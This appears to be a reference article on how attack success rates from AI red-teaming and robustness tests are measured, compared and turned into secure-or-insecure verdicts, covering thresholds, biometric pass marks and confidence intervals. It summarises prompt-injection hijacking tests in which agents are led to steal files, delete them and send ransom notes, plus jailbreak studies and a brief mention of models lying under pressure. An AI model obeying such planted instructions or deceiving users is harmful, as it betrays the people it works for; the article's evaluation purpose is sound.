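# Small differences in attack success rate and the verdict of secure or insecure: precision and decision thresholds in robustness testing

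## What does an attack success rate measure, and how does it become a verdict?

Robustness testing means attacking an AI system to find out how often an attacker can make it misbehave. The tester may be the developer, a government institute or an outside firm, and the work is also called "red teaming" or "adversarial testing". It usually produces an attack success rate, the share of attacks that worked. Someone then decides whether that rate is low enough by comparing it with a decision threshold, the rate above which they declare the system insecure.

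Red teaming used to consist mainly of finding ways past safeguards and describing them. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift towards numbers, which developers and researchers now use to claim that one system is more vulnerable than another or that a fix has worked. Attack success rates on older tests have also become small. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes commonly used robustness evaluations as already saturated by the company's latest models, meaning that these tests leave little room to show further improvement. Once most systems score in the low single digits, a threshold in that range will be close to many of their scores, and a difference of a percentage point or two can decide the verdict.

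### One test from start to finish

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), illustrates these steps with a real test of an AI agent. An agent is a language model connected to tools such as email and file storage so that it can carry out tasks. This one used the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That model is long out of date, so its scores are only of historical interest, but testers still follow much the same procedure.

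A test starts from a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may do, including how many attempts are allowed. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) insist on one in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* because a claim of robustness without it is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. In CAISI's test, the attacker plants instructions in an email, a file or a website that the agent will read while doing its job, and wants the agent to obey them.

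CAISI took most of its set-up from AgentDojo, an open-source framework from researchers at ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a Slack channel and a bank. Each scenario pairs a legitimate task from the user with the attacker's goal, a malicious task. CAISI added malicious tasks of its own, including running a program from an untrusted source and sending all of the user's cloud files to a stranger.

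The tester then makes the attempts. In each one, the agent works on the user's task, reads the planted text, and either follows it or doesn't. CAISI ran AgentDojo's existing attacks and new ones that its staff developed for this model with the UK AI Security Institute.

After each attempt, a judge (a person, a rule or another model) decides whether the attack succeeded. CAISI counted an attack as successful if the agent completed the malicious task. Success is harder to judge in tests of harmful plain-text answers, because someone must decide whether a half-useful, half-evasive reply counts.

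Last, the tester divides the number of successes by the number of attempts. For one group of five malicious tasks, with a single attempt each time, CAISI reports an average success rate of 57%. This average weights the tasks equally, though some would do far more harm than others. One was to send an innocuous email to an untrusted recipient; another was to steal copies of the user's largest files, delete the originals and send a ransom note. CAISI found that success rates varied widely among the tasks and warned against dismissing data theft merely because it rarely succeeded.

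What goes into the count needs stating as well. Chouldechova and colleagues call the term "attack success rate" misleading, because in most jailbreak studies (tests of prompts that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse) the figure is a share of goals, and a goal may have absorbed many attacks. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write the common definition out. With n goals and up to K responses per goal,

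attack success rate = (number of goals on which the judge passes at least one response) / n.

Other testers divide successful attempts by all attempts. Suppose a tester makes five attempts at each of 20 goals, and three attempts succeed, each at a different goal. The attack success rate is 3% by attempts and 15% by goals. With a 5% threshold, the system passes if the tester counts attempts and fails if the tester counts goals, so testers have to report which they counted.

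### Altered images and hostile prompts

Much of the method comes from research on image classifiers, which assign pictures to categories. The attacker slightly alters an ordinary picture so that the classifier gets it wrong. Carlini and colleagues give the usual limit on the attacker as a small number, ε (epsilon). In one common version, no pixel may change by more than ε. Researchers assume that such a small change doesn't affect the picture's true category, so any new label is a mistake.

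Researchers in this field report robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the classifier still gets right under attack. According to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), the standard practice is to report clean accuracy, measured on unaltered images, alongside robust accuracy under a standardised attack such as AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attack methods. For CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small photographs in ten categories, the most robust model in the paper's catalogue under the pixel rule has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%, at an ε of 8 steps on a scale of 255.

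The attack success rate depends on which images are counted. Subtracting the robust accuracy from 100 gives 24.7%, but that includes the 6.4% of images that the model misclassified without any attack. Counting only the images it originally classified correctly, the attack caused errors on 18.3 out of 93.6, or about 19.6%. Both figures are defensible, and they differ by about five points. *JevBreak* (2026), a study of attacks on models that make decisions about text records, uses the second method and computes success only over the records that each model initially got right.

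With language models and agents, the attack is text, whether a prompt typed by the user or an instruction planted in a web page, and the score is the attack success rate. A high rate is bad, unlike a high robust accuracy. More importantly, prompts have no natural ε. An attacker can write anything at any length, so the threat model has to limit how many tries he gets, what he knows about the defence, and which channel he can write to.

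### The measured rate and the true rate

Users of a robustness test care about attacks it did not include. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a medical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on the old one. Those figures are facts about the patients in the trial, but doctors want to know about other patients, for whom the figures are only estimates. Similarly, an attack success rate is only an estimate of the attack success probability, the paper's term for what this reference calls the true rate.

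The true rate is well defined only if the threat model fixes three things: the goals an attacker might have and how common each is, the conditions the attacker works under, and a standard of success. Chouldechova and colleagues describe that standard as an oracle, an expert who rules on whether a response really breaks the policy. The test replaces the oracle with a judge, which is often a poor substitute. The measured rate is the average of the judge's verdicts J over the n goals tested, and the true rate is the probability that the oracle's verdict s is "success" on a goal drawn at random from all those in scope. The two rates can differ because the n goals were unrepresentative by chance, or because J and s disagree.

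This scheme treats the attack method as one of the conditions, so a tester could estimate a weak attack's success probability perfectly and still learn very little about what a better attacker would do. The relevant true rate for a security verdict is that of the best attack the threat model permits. Carlini and colleagues use this idea in one of their definitions for images, which takes the worst result that any permitted change could cause for each picture and then averages over pictures.

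A few hundred or a few thousand random samples are often enough to estimate an average, but random sampling is an unreliable way to find the worst case. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a system fails one time in a billion, and a tester who tries a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing it fail. An adversary doesn't choose inputs at random, so the tester has to search for failures deliberately, with the best attack methods available.

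Searching for attacks tends to understate the success rate, because successes that the tester finds and judges correctly are real, while any that the tester misses are recorded as resistance. A stronger search on the same inputs can therefore only lower robust accuracy. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports this for one classifier, which scored 42.3% on 1,000 images under one standard attack and 38.8% under AutoAttack. *JevBreak* notes in its limitations section that its rates describe the tested sample and the attack procedure, and that a failed search does not establish that a record is robust.

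### What a percentage can be evidence for

People use attack success rates to support claims of very different strength, and a rate that is sufficient evidence for one claim may be useless for another.

The weakest claim is that an attack exists. One genuine success proves it, and the percentage hardly matters. Chouldechova and colleagues call this kind of red teaming an "existence proof" and exempt it from most of their criticism. In a public competition that CAISI helped to analyse, over 400 participants made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models, and they found successful attacks against every model. That finding doesn't need a confidence interval, but it does require checking carefully that the judge was right about the successful cases.

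Comparing two systems is more demanding, because the two rates must estimate the same kind of quantity. Chouldechova and colleagues found that a well-known study of two jailbreak methods did not meet this requirement. The study reported success rates of 89% and 31%, but the first method had 392 sampled responses per goal in which to find a success, while the second had only one. The rates may accurately describe what happened in the experiment, but they don't show which method is more effective.

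The claim that a system is secure enough to use needs the most support. It requires a defensible threshold, an attack success rate below it, and grounds for thinking that the attacks in the test were about as good as those the system will meet. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal", because a defence is truly effective only if no attack gets past it. *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* (Carlini, 2018), since replaced by the longer paper, gives the example of a cipher that shifts every letter by 13 places. Anyone can break it by shifting the letters back. Changing the shift to 14 makes the known attack fail every time, so the new cipher has a perfect score against existing attacks but is as worthless as the old one.

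Whoever sets a threshold above zero accepts that some attacks will succeed. Because no finite test can show that no attack works, failing is easier to establish than passing. If a crude attack's success rate exceeds the threshold, and the judge is sound, a better attack's rate would exceed it too, but a crude attack's rate below the threshold doesn't show whether a better attack would also stay below it.

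### Three successes in a hundred

As a running example, suppose a tester picks 100 attack goals and makes one attempt at each, so the share of goals achieved equals the share of attempts that succeed. The judge counts three successes. With a decision threshold of 5%, the tester must decide whether the system passes.

Three successes on 100 goals is a measured rate of 3%, which passes a 5% threshold. Whether the true rate is below 5% is much less clear, for four reasons. The first is chance, since another 100 goals from the same source might have produced one success, or six. Testing 10,000 goals would take care of this problem but not the other three. The second is the number of attempts, because a real attacker may not stop after one. The third is the choice of judge. Nguyen and colleagues scored one type of attack at 96.0% with a judge that looks for refusal phrases and at 2.7% with a language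 model applying stricter criteria. The fourth is that the attack may have been weak. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of instructions hidden in web content, fixed attacks succeeded on between 0.49% and 4.00% of tasks across seven agents, so all seven would have passed under a 5% threshold. When the attacker could revise the text over as many as 64 attempts, the rates ranged from 30.66% to 95.41%.

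Two other systems, with measured rates of 60% and 62%, both fail the same 5% threshold. The gap between them is two points, the same as between 3% and 5%, but here it doesn't affect the verdict, since both would still fail if a second run reversed their order. The gap might interest a buyer choosing between the two. The verdict depends on the distance to the threshold, which is 55 points for one system and 57 for the other. Chance in the draw of 100 goals does not plausibly explain a distance that large, and a stronger attack would only widen it. A judge that counts harmless replies as successes could explain it, so a tester who doubts this verdict should read a few dozen of the supposed successes rather than investigate the difference between 60% and 62%.

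## Where does the line between secure and insecure lie?

The 5% threshold in the running example was an assumption, and changing it changes which differences in attack success rate affect the verdict. If one system has an attack success rate of 4% and another has 6%, only the first passes at a threshold of 5%, but both fail at 1% and both pass at 10%. People in different branches of security choose very different thresholds.

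### Ciphers, computer systems and classifiers

In the 2019 USENIX talk *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini compared the attack success rates that three fields design for with the rates at which they consider a defence broken.

| Field | Designed for | Broken at | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 2^-128 (about 3 in 10^39) | 2^-127 | 2 times |
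| Computer systems | 2^-32 (about 1 in 4 billion) | 2^-20 (about 1 in a million) | 4,096 times |
| Machine learning | 2^-1 (50%) | 2^0 (100%) | 2 times |

Carlini credits the comparison to David Evans of the University of Virginia. Evans's (2018) keynote, *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?*, included a similar table with a column on whether each field expects proofs of security. The entries were "required" for cryptography, "common" for system security and "making progress?" for machine learning.

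A cipher with a 128-bit key has 2^128 possible keys, so a single guess has a 2^-128 chance of being right. The designers claim that no attacker can do better than guessing. An attack with twice that chance would still be useless in practice, but it would refute the claim, and cryptographers would worry that someone could improve the attack.

Computer systems can tolerate a higher chance of a successful attack. *The Meaning of Attack-Resistant Systems* (Ganesh, Banescu and Ochoa, 2015) analyses a defence that scrambles a program's instructions with a secret random key and unscrambles each one just before it runs. If an attacker injects code without knowing the key, each instruction becomes effectively a random 32-bit string. On a processor with fewer than 2^7 valid instructions, the chance that such a string is valid is at most 2^-25, or about 1 in 34 million. If it isn't valid, the program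 crashes and restarts with a new key. At one try per second, an attacker would need more than a year on average to get past even this first step.

The machine-learning figure reflects how poor the defences were. In another talk, Carlini (2019) called adversarial training, which means training a classifier on attacked images, "the last hope" and said it "only works half of the time". If a defence is expected to fail half the time, only failure every time counts as breaking it. A better attack that raises the success rate from 50% to 53% changes very little, because nobody who needed a reliable classifier would have trusted one that failed 50% of the time.

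Small differences in attack success rate have come to matter more as rates have fallen. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's catalogue misclassifies about a quarter of attacked images (roughly 2^-2), while a language model with a 3% attack success rate is at about 2^-5. A rise of three points from 3% doubles the rate, and may change the verdict if the threshold is nearby.

### Is one working attack enough?

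On the strictest view of security, the attack success rate hardly matters. Portmann and Renner (2021) point out in *Security in quantum cryptography* that a single successful hack is enough to show that a cryptographic scheme is insecure. By this standard, systems with success rates of 0.5% and 50% are both insecure.

Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, thinks AI researchers apply this standard unfairly. They expect a defence to hold across many models, datasets and adapted attacks without making the system less useful, but they may publish an attack that breaks only one version of one model under favourable conditions. Zhang's example is a family of attacks that reconstruct training data, which work best when the model processes a single training example at a time.

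Unfairness to people who build defences is a weak objection if the attackers are real, since real attackers don't have to be fair. A more serious problem is that nearly every system fails. Evans notes that every classifier with boundaries between its categories has adversarial examples, and the competition that CAISI helped to analyse produced successful attacks on all 13 models. A standard that every available product fails can't help a buyer choose between them, though it may be a reason not to buy any of them for a job where a single successful attack would be a disaster.

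Still, the strict view accounts for a single method that works every time, which an average can hide. The introduction to ISO/IEC 30107-3 (ISO, 2023), an international standard for testing whether fingerprint and face readers detect fakes, compares two hypothetical systems that each face ten kinds of fake. One stops 90% of the fakes overall, by catching nine kinds every time and the tenth never. The other stops 85% of each kind. In a security analysis, ISO ranks the first system lower despite its five-point lead in the average, because anyone who discovers the tenth kind of fake will get in every time. The ranking reverses if something else keeps that kind of fake away from the reader.

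Attackers can often choose their targets as well. Evans describes an attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier that needed an average of 60,378 queries to find each adversarial image. For the 20 easiest images, the average was 15,795, and a simple search strategy found 20 adversarial images with a query count within about 30% of the minimum. An attacker who can use any 20 images therefore needs far fewer queries per image than the overall average.

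An attack that works reliably and that other people can reproduce is enough to call a system insecure, even if the average attack success rate is low. One success in a thousand tries that nobody can reproduce is much weaker evidence, and how much it should count depends on how much harm such a success would do.

### Working out a threshold from exposure

The alternative is to accept that some attacks will succeed and decide how many are tolerable. Cryptographers do this too. Portmann and Renner describe security with a number, ε, which they interpret as the probability that a protocol fails, and they say that whoever applies the protocol must be able to specify the largest ε they would tolerate. (This has nothing to do with the ε that limits changes to an image.)

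For an AI system exposed to attackers, the calculation is short:

threshold per attempt = tolerated successes per year / hostile attempts per year.

Suppose an operator expects 10,000 hostile attempts a month and can tolerate one success a year. That is 120,000 attempts a year, so the threshold is 1 in 120,000, or about 0.0008%. A per-attempt success rate of 3% would mean 3,600 successes a year, and 5% would mean 6,000, so neither rate is low enough for this operator. The 5% threshold suits someone who expects 20 hostile attempts a year and can tolerate one success.

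One success a year is an average, however. If the attempts are independent, a system exactly at this threshold has about a 63% chance of at least one successful attack in any given year. An operator who wants a 95% chance of a year with no successful attacks would need a rate of about 1 in 2.3 million.

The more serious an attack is, the fewer successes an operator can tolerate, and the lower the threshold has to be. Suppose attackers attempt each of two of CAISI's malicious tasks 120,000 times a year. An operator might tolerate 120 stray emails a year but only one ransom note in ten years. The thresholds would then be 1 in 1,000 for the emails and 1 in 1.2 million for the ransom notes, so a single threshold for the average success rate across both tasks would make little sense.

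Under this approach, security depends on the deployment as well as the model. An operator who cuts hostile attempts from 120,000 to 1,200 a year by blocking suspicious accounts can tolerate an attack success rate 100 times higher.

One of the two main objections is that nobody knows the inputs. The number of attempts is a guess, and it will rise once attackers hear that a system is easy to break. This is true, but a rough guess is often good enough. If the operator above has overestimated the attempts tenfold, the threshold becomes 1 in 12,000, and a system with a 3% attack success rate is still 360 times over it. The guess needs to be accurate only when the measured rate is close to the resulting threshold.

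The other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know what people will use it for. xAI (2025) says in its risk management framework that it is difficult to anticipate all of the public's potential applications. Portmann and Renner face the same problem with cryptographic keys. They defend rating a protocol that leaks one bit of a key with probability ε the same as one that leaks the whole key with probability ε, because that one bit might protect the only part of the message that matters. They limit the probability of any failure, serious or not, and leave whoever uses the protocol to judge the consequences. A model developer could likewise publish success rates for each kind of attack and let each operator set a threshold. That works for a company that builds the model into its own product, but members of the public who use a chatbot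 directly have no operator but the developer, so the developer must choose a threshold for them.

Portmann and Renner also warn that failures add up over repeated use. One remedy they mention is to halve the failure probability every year, which keeps the total over any lifetime below twice the first year's. The same bound holds for an AI system whose exposure to attack stays constant, if its developer can halve the attack success rate every year even as attackers improve.

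### Claiming only an improvement

Many researchers avoid choosing a threshold and claim only that their defence is better than none. Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2018), in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, give a formal version. They call a defence effective against an attack if

success rate with the defence ≪ success rate without it,

or if the attacker must change the image much more to keep the same success rate. The symbol ≪ means "much smaller than". How much smaller, the definition leaves open.

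Sharad and colleagues tested defences that add randomness to an image before the classifier sees it. Against an attacker who knew the classifier but not the defence, their method correctly classified 53.44% of ImageNet images under one simple attack, and they described defences of this type as offering "decent robustness". Attackers who also knew the defence defeated all three methods in the study. More randomness forced those attackers to take more steps or make larger changes to the image, which Sharad and colleagues count as a positive though limited effect. Whether that effect would satisfy the second half of their definition depends on what "much more" means.

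A relative claim needs no estimate of exposure or harm. Researchers with a new defence often have neither, and an honest comparison with the undefended system is still useful to others working on the problem. But a relative claim can't support a verdict of secure. Cutting the success rate from 80% to 20% is a large improvement, yet the operator who faces 120,000 attempts a year would still see 24,000 of them succeed. Halving a rate of 1 in 100,000 is a smaller relative improvement, but it would bring a system under that operator's threshold.

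Cryptographic definitions look more exact but leave a similar choice open. Ganesh and colleagues call a defence attack-resistant if the attacker's chance of success is "negligible" in a security parameter n, such as the length of a secret key. In cryptography, "negligible" means that the chance eventually shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other such power as n grows. This describes what happens as keys get longer, not whether a particular key is long enough. In their processor example, someone still has to decide whether 1 in 34 million is small enough, which depends on how many tries the attacker gets.

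### Pass marks for fake fingers and faces

Biometrics, the recognition of people by fingerprints, faces and similar traits, is a useful comparison because its testers attack a system repeatedly, count the successes and apply published pass marks. They attack with physical fakes, such as printed photographs, masks and moulded fingerprints.

In 2018, Google began classing fingerprint and face readers on Android phones as strong if fakes and imitations succeeded at most 7% of the time, and as weak above that (Mohan, 2018, *Better Biometrics in Android P*). Only strong readers could authorise payments. Mohan, a security engineer on the project, called the split "a slight oversimplification" and wrote that 7% was an appropriate standard to start with for other methods because most fingerprint readers already scored about that. Google therefore based the threshold on what existing products could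 do. Mohan added that it might come down as the technology improved.

Google has kept the 7% limit but has since replaced the two categories with three classes. Android's *Measure biometric unlock security* defines them by the spoof acceptance rate, the share of attempts with a fake that unlock the phone. Class 3 readers, the strongest, may accept up to 7% of fakes, Class 2 up to 20% and Class 1 up to 30%. A Class 3 reader can unlock the phone for up to 72 hours before the owner has to enter a PIN, pattern or password, and can release secret keys to apps. A Class 2 reader can unlock it for up to 24 hours, or less if the phone sits idle for four hours or three attempts fail, and can't release those keys. A Class 1 reader has the same time limits and isn't available to apps.

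A small difference in attack success rate can have large consequences or none, depending on whether it crosses a class boundary. If the other requirements are met, a reader at 6% is in Class 3 and one at 8% is in Class 2, while readers at 9% and 11% are both in Class 2. Yet Android recommends a test with a margin of error of five points, so a measured 7% could mean a true rate anywhere from 2% to 12%. Such a test can't reliably distinguish the 6% reader from the 8% one.

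Android also caps the acceptance rate for any one kind of fake at 40%. In ISO's example, the system that let in 10% of all fakes because it accepted every fake of one kind would therefore fail all three classes. The system that let in 15% of every kind could enter Class 2.

Other testers set very different limits. *PAD Testing* (2022), a leaflet from the commercial laboratory iBeta, lists iBeta's own pass marks alongside those of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that certifies login methods. PAD stands for presentation attack detection, which means detecting fakes. The table uses a hypothetical case in which fakes succeed 3% of the time.

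| Scheme | Highest success rate allowed | Verdict at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| iBeta, Level 1 (materials up to $30) | 0% | Fail |
| iBeta, Level 2 (materials up to $300) | 1% | Fail |
| FIDO, Level 1 | 15% | Pass |
| FIDO, Level 2 | 7% | Pass |
| Android, Class 3 | 7% | Pass |

The schemes measure slightly different things and use different fakes. iBeta tests whether a system can tell live people from fakes, using 900 presentations at Level 1 and 750 at Level 2, while FIDO uses 2,100 to test whether the system accepts a fake as a particular person. A product that scores 3% in one test could score 10% in another, so a pass mark is meaningful only for its own test. Android's Class 3 even has separate limits for simple fakes (7%) and more elaborate ones (20%).

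None of these limits comes from ISO/IEC 30107-3, although iBeta's leaflet presents its two levels as part of the standard. VU Security's *ISO/IEC 30107-3*, a vendor's guide, calls this the industry's most repeated mistake, and iBeta itself states that ISO standards set no limit that amounts to certification. The standard covers how to test and report. According to the summary in ISO (2023), it does not cover assessing the security of a whole system, and its introduction says the choice of product depends on the needs of the application. The contents list in ISO (2020) shows that a companion standard, ISO/IEC 19989-3, does include a clause on maximum error rates.

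Biometric Update's *Biometrics pros school Google on Android PAD specs* reports criticism that Android's 7% limit for deliberate fakes is too high, and that a reader should be closer to 1% to count as strong. The critics have a point, since a threshold based on what current products achieve will pass most of them, whether or not they are safe. The 7% limit is also 3,500 times higher than Android's limit for accidental matches, which requires readers in all three classes to accept a randomly chosen wrong finger or face no more than once in 50,000 tries.

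A 7% attack success rate may still be tolerable for a phone because it is hard to attack. The attacker has to get hold of the phone, make a convincing copy of its owner's finger or face, and succeed before the phone requires a PIN. Someone attacking a chatbot, however, can send thousands of prompts from another country at almost no cost. An AI developer who adopted the 7% figure because it has worked for phones would be ignoring these differences.

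### What AI developers have published

Frontier safety policies, in which AI developers describe how they will keep severe risks acceptable, are an obvious place to look for a pass mark. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published such a policy. At least one of these policies, xAI's framework of August 2025, set a numerical limit on how often a model may answer "restricted queries", the harmful requests it is supposed to refuse. As *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes it, the company would deploy a system only with "an answer rate of less than 1 out of 20".

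This is the same 5% as in the running example, but it is hard to interpret without a threat model. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, another version of the same critique, objects that xAI didn't specify whether the limit applies with or without jailbreaks. Without jailbreaks, the test measures how often the model answers people who ask openly, and a model could pass easily while still answering anyone who uses a known jailbreak. The critic also complains that xAI didn't report whether it had met the limit, and considers even compliance weak evidence of safety. The arithmetic supports the last point, since a model that just met the limit could answer nearly 500 of every 10,000 restricted queries, and a patient user could keep asking.

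The same framework also required a dishonesty rate of less than 1 in 2 on MASK, which tests whether models lie under pressure. This limit matches the 2^-1 that Carlini gave for machine learning, although a dishonesty rate isn't an attack success rate in the usual sense.

xAI's framework of June 2026 takes a different approach. xAI (2026) promises to apply acceptance criteria to each risk, with a "margin of security", and to review "risk tiers" before release. The section on accepting risks gives no numerical limit for any of these. The final decision is to reflect an overall judgement of the evidence, including how reliable the tests were.

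A fixed limit of 5% rewards a developer for running a weak test, and a judgement that takes the quality of the test into account can avoid that. But outsiders can't check a verdict reached this way. If xAI reported a success rate of 3% under the 2026 framework, a reader couldn't tell whether it had passed comfortably, passed narrowly or failed. There is also no agreed method for developers to adopt, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) includes setting risk criteria among its topics.

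## When can sampling error change the verdict?

Comparing a measured rate directly with a threshold produces a fair number of wrong verdicts, even with a perfect judge and the best attack the threat model permits, because the measured rate depends on which goals the tester happens to draw. Suppose a system has a true rate of 6%, so it should fail a 5% threshold. On 100 randomly drawn goals, it has a 28% chance of scoring below 5% and passing. At a true rate of 8%, the chance is still 9%.

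Sampling error is easier to deal with than a biased judge or a weak attack, because testers can calculate its likely size.

### The range around a measured rate

The usual calculation treats a test as n yes-or-no trials. Each trial has the same probability p of success, and no trial affects another. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, model jailbreak tests this way. If a tester repeated the whole test many times with fresh goals, the measured rates would scatter around p, and their typical distance from it is the standard error:

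standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n).

The tester doesn't know p, so they use the measured rate instead. For three successes on 100 goals, the standard error is √(0.03 × 0.97 / 100), or about 1.7 percentage points. Halving the standard error requires four times as many goals.

The simplest 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured rate. It assumes that the scatter follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve, which is reasonable for rates near 50%. Beyer and colleagues give the example of 75 successes on 150 prompts, for which the simple method gives 42.0% to 58.0% and a more exact method they use gives 41.7% to 58.3%. Both ranges are wide, and 150 prompts is a typical number. Beyer and colleagues report that common sets of harmful prompts contain only 100 to 500, and that some studies test as few as 40.

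The simple method fails when the measured rate is near 0% or 100%. For three successes in 100, it gives an interval of −0.3% to 6.3%, which includes impossible negative rates. With no successes, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, wrongly implying that 100 failed attacks prove the true rate is zero. A system with a true rate of 1% has a 37% chance of showing no successes on 100 goals, so the 95% interval contains the true rate only about 63% of the time. The standard error depends on the measured rate, so when the measured rate is too low by chance, the margin around it is also too narrow.

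The Wilson interval avoids this by working backwards. It includes every possible true rate p for which the measured rate would be within 1.96 standard errors of p, with the standard error calculated from p itself. Solving for p gives

(r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where r is the measured rate and z is 1.96. For three successes in 100, the interval is 1.0% to 8.5%. For none in 100, it is 0% to 3.7%.

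The Clopper-Pearson interval, which Beyer and colleagues use, does not rely on the normal curve. For three successes in 100, it runs from 0.6% to 8.5%. If the true rate were 8.5%, there would be a 2.5% chance of three or fewer successes, and if it were 0.6%, there would be a 2.5% chance of three or more.

A regulator who has promised a 95% guarantee needs Clopper-Pearson intervals, while Wilson intervals are fine for most other work. Clopper-Pearson intervals contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, and are usually wider as a result. Wilson intervals contain it close to 95% of the time on average, but can drop below that for particular rates. With a true rate of 1% and 100 goals, for example, the Wilson interval contains the true rate 92% of the time and the Clopper-Pearson interval 98% of the time.

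Both methods assume that the goals are a random sample, but testers usually write or select them. When they do, the interval describes the results that another set of goals from the same source might have given. It does not cover goals that the source would never produce.

### Pass, fail or undecided

A verdict that allows for sampling error has three possible outcomes. The system passes if the whole confidence interval for its attack success rate is below the threshold and fails if the whole interval is above it. If the interval includes the threshold, the verdict is undecided.

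In the running example, three successes on 100 goals give an interval of 1.0% to 8.5%, which includes the 5% threshold, so the verdict is undecided. Thirty successes on 1,000 goals give the same 3% rate but an interval of 2.1% to 4.3%, so the system passes. A system with 60 successes on 100 goals has an interval of 50% to 69%, so it fails and needs no further testing.

With Wilson intervals and a 5% threshold, the numbers of successes that lead to each verdict are as follows.

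| Goals tested | Pass | Undecided | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1 to 9 | 10 or more |
| 1,000 | 36 or fewer | 37 to 63 | 64 or more |
| 10,000 | 457 or fewer | 458 to 542 | 543 or more |

On 100 goals, a single successful attack prevents a pass. A true rate of 3% is low enough to pass, but a system with that rate has only about a 5% chance of getting through 100 goals without a successful attack. A tester with a budget for 100 goals should therefore expect the verdict for such a system to be "undecided".

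The rule is also much stricter than many existing pass marks. With the five-point margin of error in Android's recommended test, a fingerprint reader would have to score below 2% to meet the 7% limit for the strongest class.

Near the boundaries, the verdict can depend on the choice of interval. If 10 of 100 attacks succeed, the system fails with a Wilson interval, whose lower end is 5.5%, but the verdict is undecided with a Clopper-Pearson interval, whose lower end is 4.9%. A tester who only cares whether the true rate is too high can use a one-sided bound, which puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side. If 1 of 100 attacks succeeds, the one-sided upper bound is 4.7%, so the system passes, although the two-sided interval extends to 5.4%. Any of these choices is defensible if the tester makes it before seeing the results.

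An operator still has to decide whether to deploy a system, so an "undecided" verdict needs a default action. If the system has access to customers' bank accounts, the sensible default is to keep it out of use until further tests give a clear pass. If a regulator is considering whether to force a product off the market, it might be reasonable to require a clear fail first. During further testing, a tester who keeps adding goals and stops as soon as the interval drops below the threshold is more likely to pass an insecure system by chance, so repeated checks need a statistical method designed for them.

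### What zero successes can prove

When no attack succeeds, there is a simple formula for the upper bound. At a true rate of p, the chance of no successes in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the one-sided 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If an attack never succeeds in n trials, the 95% upper bound on its true success rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.0. So no successes in 100 trials means the true rate is probably below 3%. With the exact bound, passing a 5% threshold takes 59 trials without a success, and passing a 1% threshold takes 299.

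The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, working as a browser agent, had a 0% success rate across 129 test scenarios. If each scenario is one trial, the upper bound on the success rate is about 2.3%. This is low enough for a 5% threshold but not for a 2% one, and it is far from showing that browser-based prompt injection has been solved.

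The amount of evidence from the 129 scenarios also depends on how many attempts the attacker made in each. Anthropic's July 2026 system card, which reports the company's tests of the model, gives attack success rates without safeguards of 3.70% when the model reasons at length before acting and 4.30% when it doesn't. Neither rate is a whole number of scenarios out of 129, since four would be 3.10%, five 3.88% and six 4.65%. If these rates come from the same scenarios, Anthropic presumably counted attempts and made more attempts than there were scenarios.

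If there were ten attempts per scenario and all 1,290 failed, the formula would give a bound of 0.23%. That bound assumes attempts within a scenario are independent, and they probably aren't. A model that ignores one planted instruction on a shopping page is likely to ignore the next one on the same page. The relevant sample size for estimating how many other scenarios might be vulnerable is still 129, and the bound is still about 2.3%.

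Thresholds based on exposure can require far more trials. The operator who expected 120,000 hostile attempts a year and could tolerate one success needed a true rate below 1 in 120,000. Showing this by testing alone would take about 360,000 independent attempts if all of them failed, or about 570,000 if one succeeded. The public competition that CAISI helped to analyse included 250,000 attempts across 13 models, which would have been too few even if all of them had targeted one model and failed. An operator with such a low threshold has to rely on something besides a success rate, such as a limit on what a hijacked agent can do.

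### Comparing two systems

Both measured rates in a comparison are subject to sampling error. If the two tests used separate random sets of goals, the standard error of the difference is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂).

The 95% margin for the difference is 1.96 times its standard error. In the same Anthropic evaluation, Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, had a success rate of 31.5% without safeguards, against 3.70% for Opus 5 (both with extended reasoning). If each rate came from 129 independent trials, the margin would be about nine points, so chance can't explain a drop of 28 points. On the same assumption, the 0.6-point gap between Opus 5 with and without extended reasoning would have a margin of about five points, so it isn't evidence of a real difference.

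The difference between two attack success rates can be statistically significant even when their confidence intervals overlap. Suppose one system has 30 successes on 1,000 goals and another has 48 on a different 1,000. The Wilson intervals are 2.1% to 4.3% and 3.6% to 6.3%, which overlap. The difference is 1.8 percentage points with a margin of error of 1.7, so it is just significant at the usual 5% level. The common practice of calling a difference real only if the intervals don't overlap is too strict because it adds the two half-widths, as though both estimates were off by their full margins in opposite directions, which is less likely than either error alone.

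Two systems can also get different verdicts without differing significantly. On 1,000 goals with a 5% threshold, a system with 36 successful attacks passes and one with 37 is undecided, but a buyer has no reason to think the first is safer.

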